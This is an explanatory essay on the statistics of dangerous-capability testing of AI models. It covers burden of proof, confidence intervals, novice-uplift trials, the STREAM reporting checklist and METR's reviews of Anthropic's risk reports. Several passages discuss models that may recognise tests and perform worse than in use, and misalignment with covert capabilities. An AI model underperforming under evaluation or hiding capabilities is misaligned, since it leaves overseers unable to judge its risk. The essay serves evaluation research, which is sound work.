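Triage systems and driverless cars do harm when they make mistakes, but some tasks, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network, are dangerous when a model does them well. AI companies test their models for such abilities before release, hoping to show that the models are still worse than experts.

### The burden of proof reverses

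A company that wants to sell a diagnostic system has to refute the presumption that the system is worse than doctors. For a dangerous task, the cautious presumption is that the model is at least as good as the experts, so the company has to show that the model is worse. A study that merely fails to show parity isn't evidence of safety, because it may have been too small to show anything.

Suppose that a model succeeds at 60% of 40 tasks and experts succeed at 70%. If we treat the results as independent samples, the difference is −10 points, with a 95% interval from about −31 to +11. The model may be far behind the experts or well ahead of them. This result can't show non-inferiority at any margin of 30 points or less, but it can't show that the model is worse either. (If the model and one expert attempt the same 40 tasks and disagree on only eight, the interval narrows to −23.5 to +3.5, which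 still includes zero.)

To support the reassuring claim, the whole interval has to lie below zero. A regulator might ask for more, since a model one point behind the experts is hardly safer than one that is level with them. If the required shortfall is 5 points, the upper end of the interval has to be below −5. The same two percentages then give these verdicts:

| Tasks per arm | Difference (95% interval) | Worse than experts? | Worse by more than 5 points? |
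|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10 (−31 to +11) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 100 | −10 (−23 to +3) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 200 | −10 (−19.3 to −0.7) | Shown | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −10 (−14.2 to −5.8) | Shown | Shown |

The rule will hold back some models that really are worse than experts. If a model's true score is 60% and the experts' is 70%, a test with 40 tasks per arm has about a 15% chance of showing that the model falls short. For a 90% chance, the company would need 473 tasks per arm.

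A company can instead compare the model with a fixed score, such as 70%, and require the upper end of the model's own interval to be below it. With 24 successes in 40 tasks, that interval runs from about 45% to 75%, so this model would not meet the requirement. As with a margin, the company has to choose the score before the test.

Random errors from careless grading shrink the measured gap between a model and experts, which makes it harder to show that the model falls short, so any mistake is on the cautious side. Comparing the model with a fixed limit lacks that protection, because the same errors can lower a model's score from 80% to 68%, wrongly putting it under a limit of 70%.

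### How a model can look weaker than it is

A company that wants to sell a model's abilities has a strong incentive to look for better prompts and tools. That incentive is weaker when a low score clears the model for release, and any shortcut in the testing then makes the model look safer.

The number of attempts is one such setting. Counting the best of several tries makes sense for breaking into a computer, where the attacker finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, but not in a clinic. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50, so a test with one attempt per task would badly understate the danger. For laboratory work, where each failure takes days and uses up materials, the score for a single attempt is a better measure of the danger.

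Safety training can also lower the score. Suppose a model refuses to answer 30 of 100 questions and gets 50 of the other 70 right. It scores 50%, but it might score about 71% for someone who finds a way around the refusals. A company that wants to know what a determined attacker could do with the model has to test a version that doesn't refuse.

Time limits and tools matter as much in this comparison as in any other. In *RE-Bench*, the AI agents did better than the experts with two hours per problem and worse with 32, so a developer who wanted a reassuring result could have reported only the 32-hour scores. A short limit can also make a slow model look less capable than experts by stopping it before it finishes. And a model that can't run code or search the web may fail at a task it could do with both tools, which an attacker would certainly provide.

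A safety claim can also be weakened by choosing experts who are too good. Comparing a model with the best people makes it harder to show that the model is superhuman, but easier to show that it falls short of experts. If specialists average 70% and the three best average 90%, a model that scores 80% is 10 points behind "experts" but still better than a typical specialist.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model does worse in tests than in use, adding more tasks makes the estimate of its ability more precise but leaves it too low.

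### What companies disclose

Readers can judge these problems only if the company describes its test in detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a 28-item checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

STREAM asks a company that compares its model with people to describe who they were and how it recruited them. The company should also give their scores, explain how their test differed from the model's, and describe how it elicited their performance, as it should for the model. A company with no human scores should explain why they would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another comparison.

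Several other checklist items concern the burden of proof. The company should state which results, if any, would "rule out" a dangerous ability, and what evidence would falsify its overall conclusion. It should also report whether it registered those conditions beforehand, which safety measures were active during the test, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. If details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. The checklist covers only reporting, so a company could follow it in full and still be describing a bad test.

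Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they picked reports that were among the most detailed of the time. The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed, so the scores measure how far practice was from the new standard, not whether any company broke a promise.

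Even so, on their best-documented tests, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the three described its elicitation in full or gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions, so readers couldn't tell what score would have led the company to the opposite conclusion.

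The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, so there was no clear evidence that it fell short on any test. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts, because they had answered a harder version of one test, in which they had to find every correct option instead of one.

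In the o3 report, the same change of format hid a difference between two models. On the easier version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader might have concluded that o3 was no more capable. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have lacked assay sensitivity because scores had reached their ceiling.

Anthropic's report included a private test of knowledge about biological weapons that had only 33 questions, and it gave no example question. With so few questions, the 95% interval for a score near 50% extends about 17 points either way. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the questions were the right ones.

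### Whether AI helps novices

A model that is worse than experts can still be dangerous if it lets people with no training do things they couldn't do before. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by randomly assigning novices to work with AI or with the internet alone. The result is reassuring if AI adds little, which means the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain has to be below a limit fixed in advance.

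STREAM doesn't cover these trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many of the limits refer to increasing people's abilities without specifying whether the comparison group already uses AI. If that group has last year's model, each new model may add only a little, and no single trial measures the total gain over having no AI. The new model also looks safer if control participants secretly use a chatbot.

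*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet only. The primary endpoint, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed a set sequence of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%).

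The 95% interval for the difference, by a method suited to small counts, runs from about −10 to +7 points, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. It rules out these models having turned a large share of novices into competent laboratory workers, but not a rise of 6 or 7 points, which would double the control arm's completion rate. The researchers caution that the result isn't very informative because so few people finished in either arm.

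Other results from the trial lean slightly towards a benefit from AI. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the individual tasks, the AI arm's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the control arm's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Yet participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better from watching someone than from reading instructions.

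Ruling out a small gain would take a much larger trial. If AI made no difference and 6% of each arm finished, investigators would need about 474 people per arm for a 90% chance of excluding a rise of 5 percentage points. They could use fewer people with an easier endpoint, such as completing a single step, but that endpoint would be a surrogate for the ability people are worried about.

AI helped novices a great deal with work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The effect was large enough to be clear even though the study had few participants. Ten people from outside science and engineering did the written and multiple-choice tasks,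 and 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks.

The two studies are compatible because one measured answers and the other measured finished laboratory work, for which a good answer is only a surrogate. But the computer study also suggests a reason not to rely too much on the laboratory result. The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Better-trained users might get more, and the laboratory researchers propose more training in future trials.

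Models have also improved since mid-2025. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in October that the company's models have very strong biological safeguards partly because "we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". A null result from older models can't outweigh those findings.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

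A model's limits can also support the case that it won't cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes (misalignment). A model with bad intentions but modest abilities would probably get caught or fail.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It concedes that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

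Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

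Jurkovic and colleagues doubt the assay sensitivity, that is, whether the methods can distinguish high risk from low. If the methods would produce a rating of "low" in either case, the rating is little evidence that the risk is low. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

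If the models' limits provide most of the reassurance, somebody has to keep showing that those limits exist, and this is getting harder. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but couldn't get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. If a model solves, for example, 36 of 38 tasks, the upper end of the interval for its success rate is above 99%, and no sensible threshold would be higher.

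METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the results fitted the trend from earlier models. This judgement is reasonable, but it isn't a statistical bound. METR wrote that a more confident judgement would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

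Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own tests. The blog commentary reports that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy by August, and that Anthropic called the risk from automated research "low" with less conviction than before. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was "very low".

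METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) with access to extensive internal data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, especially if the old wording was vague, but readers need to know whether it had already seen the scores of the models it was about to judge. Once a company can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, it has to rely on safeguards instead, and test them against people trying hard to get round them.
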